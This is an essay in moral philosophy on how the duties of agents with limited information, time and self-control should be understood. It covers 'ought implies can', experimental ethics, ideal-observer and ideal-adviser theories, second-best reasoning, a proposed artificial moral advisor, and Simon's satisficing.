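In Smith's version, Harry has no evidence about the probabilities, so he is short of both information and time to think. In the version given in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Zimmerman's *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Harry's evidence does settle the probabilities, but he has not worked them out and must choose a treatment now. Here only his reasoning is limited, and E still looks like the conscientious choice.

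### A regress of standards

Zimmerman used the argument from conscientiousness against the objective view, but it works equally well against his own prospective view. A conscientious Harry would choose E even though he knows that E does not have the highest expected value. If conscientious people never knowingly do wrong, then E is not wrong, and the prospective view is false.

*Minimax*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does favour E. It relies on the same values as the prospective view but needs no probabilities. However, it fails as a general account of duty. Even if Harry knew the colleague's figures, minimax would require him to accept a 90% chance that Renee loses the use of a foot in order to avoid a 1% chance that she loses the use of a hand. A doctor who did not know all the possible outcomes could not apply minimax either. The argument would then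 lead to a standard that needed still less information, and so on.

Smith calls the conclusion that minimax is the true account of duty "wild". She concludes that the argument from conscientiousness is defective and cannot establish any account of duty.

Zimmerman had already argued in 2008 that people ought to do what is prospectively best, whether or not they know what it is. He admitted that this was unhelpful, but said he had rejected the objective view because Jill's case shows that people are not always obliged to do what is actually best, not because that view was unhelpful. Smith replies that the case shows this only because Jill cannot tell which drug is best, and that nobody would need the prospective view if everyone knew everything. Her reply seems right, since an objectivist could just as well tell Jill to give whichever drug is the cure, whether or not she knows which it is.

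### Counting only the evidence an agent has used

By 2014, Zimmerman accepted that a conscientious Harry would choose E. He kept the argument from conscientiousness and changed the prospective view to fit it. On the revised view, a person's duty depends only on the evidence she has "availed herself" of. The relevant probabilities are the justified degrees of belief she has actually formed, even if her evidence would justify others. If she has formed no probabilities at all, a rule that does not use them applies, and for Harry such a rule can favour E.

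The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a counterintuitive consequence of Zimmerman's revised view. Suppose someone has to choose immediately between two acts that offer the same possible benefit. The first could be disastrous and the second is at worst neutral, so she concludes that she must do the second. Then she finds she has another moment to think, goes through her evidence, and realises that the first act is more likely to bring the benefit and very unlikely to go wrong. She would naturally say that her first conclusion was mistaken, but the revised view implies that it was correct and that her duty changed when she thought again.

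People who think badly can also end up with fewer duties. Suppose the defence has refuted the case against an innocent man, but unconscious racial bias leads the jurors to misjudge the evidence and convict him. If their duty depends on all the evidence they have, they ought to acquit, and he has a right to be acquitted. On the revised view, their duty depends on what their remaining beliefs would favour once the irrational ones are set aside, and that may not be acquittal. Similarly, a man who has forgotten that he borrowed a book may have no duty to return it. The reviewer's most disturbing example is a Nazi doctor who sincerely believes that his prisoners' suffering counts for nothing. Their right not to be experimented on would depend on whether he appreciates the value of what he is destroying.

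Zimmerman can say that people often have a duty to think harder, and he allows that "obligation" may have other senses. But someone who only wanted to know her duty, as he now defines it, could find it by discarding her unjustified beliefs and seeing what followed from the rest. As the reviewer points out, no conscientious person would be satisfied with that if she could examine her evidence further.

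The revision does not fully solve the original problem either. Suppose Harry has formed a justified probability for every outcome of fifty possible treatments but has no time to do the multiplication and addition needed to compare them. On the revised view, his duty still seems to be to give whichever treatment the calculation would favour. If a colleague who has done the calculation tells him only that the safest treatment is not the best, he again knows that he should give a different treatment but not which one.

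### Being able to do an act and being able to find it

The principle that *ought implies can* protects limited agents more directly. Under this principle, an agent has a duty to do something only if she can do it. Von Kriegstein illustrates it with a hiker who comes across a stranger whose arm is trapped under a rock. She ought to lift the rock if she can. If she instead arrives a split second after the stranger has fallen off a 200-metre cliff, she has no duty to rescue him. The principle is attractive because it rules out absurd demands and makes duties useful to a person deciding what to do.

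In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) used the principle that ought implies can to argue against the theory that people ought always to do what will in fact have the best consequences. Her argument relies on an analogy with chess. She cannot beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, although some sequence of moves would defeat him and she is able to play every move in it. Similarly, a person may be able to perform each of the acts open to them and yet be unable to produce the best consequences, because they do not know which act would do so. If ought implies can, they have no duty to produce the best consequences, so the theory is false.

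The answer depends largely on what "can" means. Howard-Snyder suggests that someone can do something only if trying would make success significantly more likely. Success need not be certain, since the tennis player Pete Sampras can ace most opponents even though he doesn't do so every time he tries. A critic might insist that anyone who beat the chess champion Karpov by luck must have been able to beat him. In that case, Howard-Snyder is prepared to grant that objective consequentialism has about a one in a billion chance of being true.

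Erik Carlson replied with the example of a locked safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. Someone who does not know the combination can still dial those digits, and doing so would open the safe. Carlson argued that in this sense the person can open it. He also argued that objective consequentialism requires a particular act that happens to produce the best consequences, such as dialling 448-961-5237, rather than an act of the type "producing the best consequences". Howard-Snyder answered these points in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999).

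Andrić (2016) agrees with Howard-Snyder about the safe. Ordinary speakers would say that the man cannot open it, just as they would say that most people cannot write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, although they could type every word of one (the example is Eric Wiland's). But Andrić thinks her argument fails, for a reason close to Carlson's second point. The formula "an act is obligatory if and only if it has the best consequences" explains what makes acts obligatory without adding a further duty to produce the best consequences. The chess player's duty is to make certain moves, and she can make them. Howard-Snyder had objected that this turns the theory into an enormous list of unrelated duties, such as one person's duty to move a pawn and another's to check her email. Andrić answers that the formula explains what all the duties on the list have in common.

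Andrić's defence succeeds, but it leaves the principle with little bearing on limited reasoning. Adelaida can press 5, and Harry can prescribe F. If only the ability to perform the act matters, both may have duties they cannot discover in time. Exempting them requires a stronger principle, under which an agent has a duty only if she can also find out which act it requires.

Hicks defends roughly this kind of principle in *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*. She holds that a person ought to do something only if they can do it as a full exercise of their agency. This means forming the intention in response to the reasons for it, and in keeping with how they are disposed to respond to reasons. Hicks applies this to a version of Jill's case with only two drugs, a safe one that will help and a risky one that is in fact the cure. To prescribe the risky drug, the careful physician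 would have to start believing for no reason that it was the cure, or suddenly stop caring about risk or evidence. Neither change would be a response to reasons, so she has no duty to prescribe it. On this principle, Adelaida has no duty to press 5 either, since she could pick it only by luck.

Such a principle risks excusing too much. Hicks accepts that if a man's grudge leaves him unable to respond to the reasons for making peace with an enemy, he has no duty to make peace today. She adds that he ought to take whatever steps he can now, such as going to therapy, to make it possible later. The philosopher Andrew Cortens raised a similar problem for Howard-Snyder, objecting that people sometimes cannot find out which moral theory is correct, so by her reasoning they would have no duty to do what they ought to do. Howard-Snyder replies that such cases are rare, because people can usually work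 out what to do with some reflection, empathy and advice. She argues that much of the remaining ignorance is people's own fault and so does not excuse them. In the few other cases, she accepts that there is nothing the person ought to do.

She also concedes that her argument may cause trouble for *subjective* consequentialism, on which duty depends on what the agent believes or has reason to believe about consequences. Qizilbash (1999) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, a comment on her paper with the same main title. He thinks she underrates the defence that objective consequentialism applies only to acts people can perform, but he argues that other arguments from "ought implies can" still discredit the theory and also cause problems for the subjective version. Replacing the facts with the agent's evidence or beliefs is therefore not enough to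 satisfy "ought implies can".

Some philosophers deny that standards depend on ability, at least for beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case, based on the work of Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, in which a mother has evidence showing that her son is guilty of a crime but is psychologically unable to assess that evidence. Feldman and Conee hold that her evidence still justifies believing he is guilty. This is plausible as a claim about what the evidence supports, but it is much less clear whether it carries over to how people ought to act.

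### Experiments on ordinary judgments

Philosophers often defend "ought implies can" by calling it intuitively obvious. Buckwalter and Turri, in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), tested whether it is obvious to other people. In eight online experiments, participants in the United States read a short story and picked one of four statements. The statements covered each combination of having or lacking a duty and being able or unable to fulfil it.

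| Experiment | Participants | Story and what varied | Share who chose "has the duty but is unable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Walter promised to collect Brown from the airport, but a car accident or clinical depression prevents him | Accident 80%, depression 88% |
| 2 | 160 | Paralysis or a panic attack stops a playground safety worker from picking up broken glass | "Ought": 98% and 89%; "duty": 88% and 95% |
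| 3 | 164 | The airport story, told about Walter or about "you" | Walter: accident 78%, depression 73%; "you": 91% and 88% |
| 4 | 41 | A lifeguard cannot reach both of two drowning swimmers | 93% |
| 5 | 81 | A bystander with paralysed legs cannot save a drowning girl | Sudden paralysis 88%, lifelong 95% |
| 6 | 81 | The bystander, or any human, would swim too slowly to save the girl | Bystander 90%, any human 95% |
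| 7 | 160 | The bystander is healthy or paralysed, and the question is about moral or legal duty | Moral duty, paralysed: 78% |
| 8 | 79 | Walter's accident again, with a question about either duty or blame | Duty: 85% |

In experiment 7, 74% of participants asked about legal duty said that the paralysed man was unable to save the girl and had no legal duty to, so participants were not ascribing duties indiscriminately. In experiment 8, 97% of those asked about blame said that Walter was unable to reach the airport and was not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that ordinary morality may accept "blame implies can" rather than "ought implies can". They also suggest that philosophers might have gone wrong because they want to excuse people who fail through no fault of their own, and so deny that those people had any duty.

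The wording may account for some of the results. In experiments 5 and 6, the alternative to "Michael ought to save the girl" was "Michael ought not save the girl", which sounds like a ban on rescuing her. Buckwalter and Turri therefore repeated experiment 5 with 80 new participants, using the word "duty", and 88% and 85% still said Michael had a duty to save her. They do not report repeating experiment 6, where the story is strangest. People who say that a man ought to save a girl whom no human could reach in time may mean only that it would be good if he did.

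A defender of the principle can also say that some participants had an earlier duty in mind. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose work is the source of the promise to Brown in the airport story, described a man who promises to meet someone at six but goes to a film at five, knowing that he will then be unable to get there. It would be absurd if he could escape his duty so easily. The defender can reply that the man did wrong at five, when he could still have kept his promise. This reply does not cover the man paralysed from birth, who never had the ability.

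The experiments make it hard to claim that "ought implies can" is simply common sense. They bear less on Adelaida's case, because she can perform the required act but cannot identify it, and nobody in the eight experiments has that problem. In every story about inability, the required act is obvious but the person cannot perform it.

Participants also took psychological limits less seriously than physical ones. In experiment 1, all of them agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to get to the airport after the car accident, but only 32% agreed when he was depressed, although they had read that he was not psychologically able to go. Ratings of whether he deserved blame, on a seven-point scale, averaged 1.95 after the accident and 4.49 when he was depressed. Of the 13 people who accepted that depression made him literally unable to go, 92% still said that he had the duty.

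### Bias that people cannot see

Business ethicists have had the same dispute about a different psychological limit. *Bounded ethicality* is the tendency of well-intentioned people to act against their own moral beliefs because of limitations they may not notice. In one experiment that von Kriegstein describes, participants, including professional accountants, played auditors for either the buyer or the seller of a company. They interpreted identical information about the company in ways that favoured their own side, even when they had strong incentives to be objective.

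If auditors cannot be objective, and ought implies can, then they seem to have no duty to be objective. Kim, Monge and Strudler, in *Bounded Ethicality and The Principle That “Ought” Implies “Can”* (2015), call this doubt the Radical Behavioral Challenge. Its general form is that people cannot generally conform to the principles business ethicists prescribe, so those principles are irrelevant in practice.

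As von Kriegstein reports, Kim, Monge and Strudler respond by reinterpreting "can". They take it to refer to what "a rational human agent acting out of respect for the moral law" could do within the laws of nature. Such an agent would not have the auditors' bias, so the auditors still have a duty to be objective. Kim, Monge and Strudler think any more lenient reading would excuse too many people, implying that drunk people have no duty to drive carefully and that racist loan officers have no duty to consider applications impartially.

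Von Kriegstein objects that a determined sceptic will accept those implications. He also argues that the proposal gives up one of the principle's main attractions, because telling an auditor what she could do if she were perfectly rational does not help her decide what to do. He tests the proposal on Adelaida's case, where it implies that she failed in her duty, because an ideally rational agent would find the square root easily. To avoid this result, Kim, Monge and Strudler would need to imagine an agent who is free of bias but still bad at arithmetic. Von Kriegstein doubts that they can describe one without first deciding which failures to excuse, since the limits behind bounded ethicality are general limits of human reasoning.

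Von Kriegstein's own solution is to restate the auditor's duty to "do an accurate audit" as "if you do an audit, do it accurately", which she can fulfil by declining the work. This explains why an accountant who volunteers for an audit while drunk does wrong if it is full of errors, whereas one who is pressed into doing it while drunk need only do her best. The restated duty does not require Adelaida to find the code, since she never took on a role that required arithmetic, and von Kriegstein thinks this is the right result.

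Declining would be a poor solution if everyone were biased all the time, because society needs auditors. Von Kriegstein notes that the evidence is less bleak than that. In every study some people appear unaffected, and researchers dispute how far unconscious racial bias influences behaviour at all. He argues that resolving to try harder is mostly futile, for much the same reason that staring at an optical illusion does not make it disappear. It is better to use an external check, as one would use a ruler on the illusion. For example, orchestras that auditioned musicians behind a screen hired many more women, and an employer can drop unstructured interviews. Such measures need testing too, since a review of three common ways of preventing corporate crime, including ethics programmes and protection for whistleblowers, found little evidence that they work.

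Kim, Monge and Strudler also recommend safeguards against bias, but von Kriegstein argues that their reading of "can" may rule them out. A perfectly rational agent cannot improve her reasoning or guard against her own likely mistakes, because her reasoning is already perfect. If nobody has a duty to do what that agent cannot do, then no real auditor has a duty to protect her work from her own bias.

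## Ideal observers and advisers, and the trouble with imitating them

Several influential theories define what is right, or what is good for a person, by what an idealised agent would approve of, want or advise. They disagree about who this agent is and whether real people should copy her or take her advice. A perfectly rational agent is an odd model for an auditor, for example, because she never has to guard against her own bias as the auditor does.

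### Observers, informed selves and advisers

Roderick Firth proposed the best-known theory of this kind in 1952. He held that to call an act right is to say that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way, for example by approving of it. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list the observer's six traits:

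- *Omniscient*: it knows all the non-ethical facts.
- *Omnipercipient*: it can imagine and use all those facts at once.
- *Disinterested*: it does not favour any particular person or thing for its own sake.
- *Dispassionate*: emotions do not sway it.
- *Consistent*: it judges like cases alike.
- *Normal*: in every other respect it resembles an average person.

The first two traits remove the limits faced by Jill, who lacked a fact, and Adelaida, who could not do a sum in time. The next three remove partiality, mood and inconsistency. Firth left ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge because a definition of "right" that relied on knowing what is right would be circular. He gave it all the other facts because picking out the morally relevant ones would also require a view about morality.

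Critics soon objected that no such being exists, and doubted that anyone could work out how it would react. People can try to be impartial, but they can hardly imagine knowing everything. This is a serious objection to using the observer as a guide, but less serious if Firth only meant to explain what moral words mean.

Other philosophers define what is good for a person by appeal to an idealised version of that person. In two examples from Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who would love pineapple has no desire to try it. Their actual desires are a poor guide to what would benefit them. Richard Brandt's remedy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), was "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts her desires with the relevant facts,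 and the desires that survive are the rational ones.

A fully informed person may, however, want things that would be useless to her before she was informed. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self would like a hard problem to work on, but that has little to do with what is good for the labourer. Peter Railton avoided this difficulty in 1986 by proposing that a person's good is what his informed and clear-thinking self would want his *actual* self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

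Michael Smith used a similar figure, an ideal adviser, to explain reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Looking back in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he describes an adviser who has no ignorance or error about how to achieve her ends, whose desires form a coherent whole, and who vividly imagines what she is choosing. He also expected idealising to remove idiosyncrasy, so that every possible ideal reasoner would end up with the same basic desires. Otherwise, what is desirable would vary from person to person.

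Michael Smith now thinks his argument that ideal reasoners would converge failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and find satisfying grounds to reject them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. We would need to know already what is desirable to say which of them reasoned ideally, but we were supposed to learn what is desirable from the convergence of ideal reasoners. Smith now tries to derive moral requirements from the nature of agency instead. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's "Internal Reasons", had asked why a person should care about unifying all of her desires, or about wanting what everybody else wants. If these doubts are right, an ideal adviser can correct a person's mistakes and still not settle which moral theory is true.

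Philosophers have described many other idealised figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists proposals in which the agent deliberates faultlessly from her existing motives or is ideally virtuous. R. M. Hare's "archangel" has superhuman powers of thought.

### The angry squash player

A woman loses a game of squash so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. If she were fully rational, she would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. But if she walks over as she actually is, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. What does she have reason to do?

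The case is Michael Smith's variation on one by Gary Watson. Tubert (2016) uses it in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* to compare two ways of consulting an idealised agent. On the *example model* (also called the exemplar model), people should do what their ideal selves would do, so the player should go over. On the *advice model*, people should do what their ideal selves would want them to do given their actual flaws. The ideal player knows how angry the real one is and would want her to leave the court and calm down.

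The advice model is better here, and it also avoids what philosophers call the *conditional fallacy*. A doctor who knew everything would never order a blood culture, so real doctors who copied her would miss information they need. An ideal adviser can recommend the culture because she considers what a doctor without her knowledge needs.

So the advice model's standard already takes an agent's limits into account, because the right answer depends on what the person being advised is like. This makes it hard to classify ideal-adviser theories as simply ignoring human limits, even though they begin with an adviser who has none.

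It is hard to say which flaws the adviser should take as given. In a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin, but it contains petrol. An adviser should not try to satisfy his desire to drink from that glass. Tubert suggests that the adviser should hold constant the person's abilities and his *unmotivated* desires, which do not depend on other desires. The man's wish for a gin and tonic is unmotivated. The adviser can disregard his wish to drink from this glass, because it depends on the wish for a gin and tonic and on a false belief.

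On this account, the model treats weak self-control and ignorance very differently. The squash player's rage changes the advice because it limits what she can do, but Jill's ignorance does not, or not in the same way. A fully informed adviser would want Jill to give drug A, which is the cure, and Adelaida to press 5, since both are physically able to. One could reply that Adelaida is not "capable" of pressing 5 in the relevant sense, but that reopens the dispute over what "can" means.

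Michael Smith accepts that his theory was about objective reasons. He adds that, under uncertainty, we can combine the desirability of each outcome with the agent's own expectations, or with the expectations her evidence supports. Jill would then give drug B, as Graham's conscientious objectivist does. This would still not help Adelaida, who has no time to work out what her evidence supports.

An adviser can also be too accommodating. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) described Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never write the review if he accepted. The best plan is to accept and write it. An adviser who takes his procrastination as given will tell him to decline, which he may welcome. An adviser who considers only what the professor is capable of doing can tell him to accept and write, but if he accepts and doesn't write, the book goes unreviewed.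 Philosophers still disagree about which advice is right. There is less room for disagreement in the squash case, because the player cannot control herself once she is within reach of her opponent.

Shemmer raises a different problem, about the adviser's motives. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that doesn't show that more cleaning would be good for the neighbour, since it may only suit John. Likewise, an informed self who wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self might be cruel. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make Railton's definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is what he was trying to define. Shemmer explores other requirements, such as that the advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to somebody the person being advised has good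 reason to trust.

### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

If the squash player goes over to her opponent, she copies one thing her ideal self would do but lacks her ideal self's calm, and the result is worse than if she had copied nothing. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about cases like this. If an economy must meet several conditions to reach the best outcome, and something prevents it from meeting one of them, then meeting the others is, in general, no longer the best policy. For example, a monopoly keeps output low to keep prices high. If its factories pollute and nobody can make them stop, breaking up the monopoly may do more harm than good, because competing firms will produce more and pollute more.

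The same thing can happen within one person. In an invented example, a doctor can offer either a treatment with a 0.5 chance of working, worth 100 to the patient if it works, or a safe alternative worth 40. An ideal doctor would estimate both the chance and the benefit correctly. This doctor is pessimistic enough to halve the chance and enthusiastic enough to double the benefit.

| What the doctor estimates correctly | Her estimate of the treatment's expected value | What she offers | True expected value |
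|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and benefit | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Treatment | 50 |
| Chance only | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | Treatment | 50 |
| Benefit only | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | Safe alternative | 40 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | Treatment | 50 |

Her two errors cancel out. If a colleague corrects her enthusiasm but not her gloom, she becomes more like the ideal doctor, but her patients do worse. Correcting the gloom first would have done no harm in this case. She cannot tell which error to correct first unless she knows about both, and then she could correct both.

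The conditions can also belong to different people. David Estlund, in *Utopophobia* (2020), imagines two surgeons, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die without an operation. The ideal plan is for Slice to cut and Patch to stitch, but Patch is going to play golf. If Slice cuts anyway, the patient will die in agony instead of peacefully, so Slice should not do his part.

Lipsey and Lancaster's result implies only that one cannot assume partial improvements help, not that they usually do harm. For some ideals, there are ways of getting closer that are sure to help. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that this is true of *coherence*, the ideal that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 0.6 confident that it will rain and 0.6 confident that it will not. The two figures should add up to 1. A common way to measure her inaccuracy is to take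 the gap between each figure and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), square the gaps and add them up. Whether or not it rains, the result is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.

If she lowers both figures to 0.55, her inaccuracy falls to 0.505, and at 0.5 each it falls to 0.5. Each step makes her more accurate whether or not it rains. But she could also become coherent by keeping 0.6 for rain and lowering the other figure to 0.4. Her inaccuracy would then be 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it does not, so she could end up less accurate than she began. Staffel argues that an incoherent thinker can always move towards coherence in a way that, like the first, improves accuracy whatever happens, so coherence is worth approaching even for people who will never reach it.

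This is a good answer for belief, but it does not automatically apply to action. When the doctor lost her enthusiasm, she judged the treatment's benefit more accurately, and she made a worse choice as a result.

### Frictionless models

The comparison between idealised agents and frictionless models in physics is easy to test with a block on a 30-degree slope. Without friction, the block accelerates at *g* sin 30° = 0.5*g*, where *g* is the acceleration of a falling object. With friction, its acceleration is

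*g*(sin 30° − *μ* cos 30°)

where *μ* measures how strongly the surfaces grip each other. If *μ* is 0.05, the acceleration is about 0.457*g*, only 9% below the frictionless figure. If *μ* is 0.6, the formula gives a negative number, and a block placed on the slope just sits there.

The frictionless model is therefore useful when friction is slight. Physicists know how to correct for friction when it isn't, and they know that the model's error shrinks steadily as the surface gets smoother. Ethics can partly do the same by using expected value to account for an agent's ignorance about which outcomes will follow. But ethics has no agreed way to correct for anger or slow thinking, and the second-best cases show that the error need not shrink steadily as agents get closer to ideal.

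The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two further differences. Physicists start with a simple model and improve it by adding realistic assumptions, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. There may also be no single ideal agent to study, only better and better ones, just as there may be no fastest possible marathon runner. Still, an ideal can show what was wrong with a real response. If a bystander freezes with stress when a child falls off a pier, imagining someone without that stress makes it clear that an immediate rescue would have been better.

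Onora O'Neill's 1987 distinction between abstraction and idealisation helps to separate good uses of ideals from bad ones. *Abstraction* leaves features out without denying that they exist, while *idealisation* assumes something false. "Doctors should try to help their patients" is abstract, since it leaves open how much any doctor knows. "Doctors know which germ they are treating" is an idealisation. O'Neill thought that all reasoning needs abstraction, but that idealisation is dangerous because conclusions drawn from false assumptions may not hold for real people. The example model involves this mistake, because under it the squash player should act as if she were calm. The advice model idealises only the adviser and describes the player as she is.

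Charles Mills made a political version of this complaint in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). His main target was political philosophy in the tradition of John Rawls, which begins with a society whose members accept just principles and comply with them. Such a society has no history of slavery or conquest to make up for, so a philosopher who studies it has little occasion to discuss racism. Mills argued that this omission is not accidental, because it serves the people who benefit from existing injustice. He also argued that a model of how something works perfectly is a good guide to the real thing only if the real thing is close to perfect. For example, a perfectly just society would not need programmes to undo the effects of past discrimination, but abolishing those programmes would not make an unjust society just.

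Estlund defends ideals against a different charge, that a standard must be wrong if nobody will ever meet it. If a man says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish by the roadside, we would not conclude that he may dump it. Estlund argues that the standard would stay the same even if everyone were equally selfish. A theory of justice can be true even if it is "hopeless", meaning that people will never live up to it.

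Estlund and Mills can both be largely right. Estlund argues that a standard can be correct even if people are unwilling to meet it. His argument doesn't support copying only parts of an ideal, which the case of Slice and Patch shows can be a mistake. Mills mainly objects to what philosophers neglect when they concentrate on perfect societies. Estlund's argument is also a weaker defence of standards that people cannot meet however hard they try, as in the case of Adelaida, whose difficulty is arithmetic rather than selfishness.

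### Why idealise, and whether anyone could be fully informed

Subjectivists about well-being believe that things are good for a person *because* she wants them. David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) why they should then care what she would want if she were better informed. He compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery would not matter. Improving people's desires makes sense if desires are evidence of what is independently good, but subjectivists deny that they are.

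A subjectivist might say that idealised desires give more plausible results. Enoch replies that many possible theories could fit our judgments about what is good, so a theory needs some further rationale. He also thinks it isn't enough to point out that people ordinarily trust informed desires more than uninformed ones, because in his view they do so believing that information helps them detect what is really good. Sobel reports that Enoch concedes his argument does not refute subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

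Sobel defends idealisation by comparing it to a careful taste test. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, a tester would have her clean her palate between tastings and make sure she was equally hungry each time. These precautions are meant to ensure that her preferences are about what the flavours are really like, and they don't assume that one flavour is best independently of her preferences. Information does the same for bigger choices. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists idealise to get convenient results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

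This is a convincing reason to remove ignorance about the options. It gives less support to some of the other proposed improvements, such as making a person's desires more unified, which do not obviously help her see what an option is like. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Connie Rosati and Sobel have each asked whether a fully informed self is possible. To compare two lives fully, the informed self must know what each is like from the inside. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a sensitive person can fully appreciate the first, and only an insensitive person can fully appreciate the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

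*Against utilitarianism* (Gwern) outlines two ways round this that Sobel (1994) considered. The informed self could live the possible lives one after another, but memories of earlier lives would change what later ones were like. Or it could forget each life before starting the next, but its verdicts at different times might conflict, and it would need some way to combine them.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. Defenders of informed desires have also replied that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and that a judge could know what a life is like without living it. Gwern suggests dropping the demand that the judge never err, since no ordinary way of judging lives could meet it. Some pairs of lives may also be impossible to rank, and a theory of well-being can allow for this without being defective.

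Norlin proposes a more modest definition, in which "full information" means everything the person is *capable* of knowing. This avoids most of the objection, but it brings the person's limits back into the standard, as limits on the adviser.

It would also help with Rosati's other worry, that people may not care what their informed selves want. An adviser who feels other people's discomfort keenly may want a tactless man to stop pointing out his friends' faults. The man lacks that empathy and may ignore the adviser, just as someone who hates chocolate would ignore a chocolate-loving version of himself.

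### An artificial adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu accept that no human could be Firth's ideal observer, and they propose software that would come closer. Their *artificial moral advisor* would gather facts, apply moral principles that its user supplies, and recommend or rank the options. For a user who cares about the environment, it could find out what her empty cup is made of and whether the contents of the nearest bin are recycled, then recommend where to throw the cup. It could also help shoppers find eggs that really come from free-range hens, or help officials choose the most effective response to an epidemic that still respects privacy and freedom.

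Like the observer, the adviser would be dispassionate and consistent, and it would be disinterested unless the user told it to favour someone. Unlike the observer, it would look only for facts that matter on the user's principles, and its advice would be conditional on those principles. "You ought to go to this restaurant" would mean "if you want to reduce animal suffering, you ought to go to this restaurant". The adviser would therefore be closer to Railton's informed self, which also starts from a particular person's concerns, than to an observer who judges for everyone.

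A user with vicious principles could get vicious advice. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that a panel of moral experts build in basic limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing. They admit that the software would be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, but reply that users who knew this would be no worse off than without the software. On matters the limits cover, however, the user would get the experts' morality instead of her own.

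The software's advice might also be too demanding. If a user asked how to be an impartial utilitarian, it might tell her to give away half her income. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as an advantage, because she would have to decide whether to give more than she does now, perhaps a third of her income, or to change her principles. Philosophers call the result of such mutual adjustment between principles and judgments *reflective equilibrium*.

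Most of this advice corrects for ignorance and slow thinking, but Giubilini and Savulescu also want the software to allow for its user's temper. They cite a study that linked low blood glucose to aggression in married couples. They suggest that a sensor could warn a user to postpone a difficult conversation, which is the same kind of advice that the ideal squash player gave the real one.

The proposal is less plausible where Giubilini and Savulescu describe the software as going through all the possible options. No computer could do that even for a week of small decisions. The software would have to leave some options out, and its user would depend on how it chose which to omit.

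*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes a system that combines several language models and treats Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser as the foundational model. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports the criticism that artificial moral advisers assume stable, universal moral principles, whereas people's values keep changing with their experience, culture and relationships. On this view, an artificial adviser should ask questions that help people think for themselves rather than act as an authority.

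The complaint about universal principles largely doesn't apply to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, which takes most of its principles from the user. The complaint about stability is stronger, because their software would record a user's answers and apply them to later choices, when she might no longer agree with them. Some critics also fear that people who rely on such advice will lose practice in moral reasoning and become easier to manipulate. An adviser that kept questioning its user would reduce both risks, but it would take up her time, and Giubilini and Savulescu proposed the software partly because shoppers have so little time.

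## Bounded rationality as a theory of how agents ought to think

Software that gives moral advice cannot examine most of its user's options, so it needs a way to choose which ones to consider. Every bounded agent has this problem. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon began the modern study of it in the 1950s. He objected that the standard theory of rational choice, in which people compare all their options and choose the best, required more information and computing ability than anyone has.

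### Satisficing

Simon's alternative was *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets a set level of quality instead of searching for the best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone looking for an apartment. To find the best choice, she would have to list every apartment, score each one for cost, size and quiet, and estimate her chance of getting it, including the chance that apartment B will still be free if the owner of apartment A turns her down. A satisficer decides what would be good enough and takes the first apartment that qualifies.

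To see why this can be sensible, suppose that apartments' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that each viewing is as bad for the searcher as a 2-point drop in the score of the apartment they end up with.

| Rule | Average number of viewings | Average score of the apartment | Score minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first that scores 50 or more | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| Take the first that scores 80 or more | 5 | 90 | 80 |
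| Take the first that scores 95 or more | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| View six and take the best | 6 | 85.7 | 73.7 |
| View a hundred and take the best | 100 | 99 | −101 |

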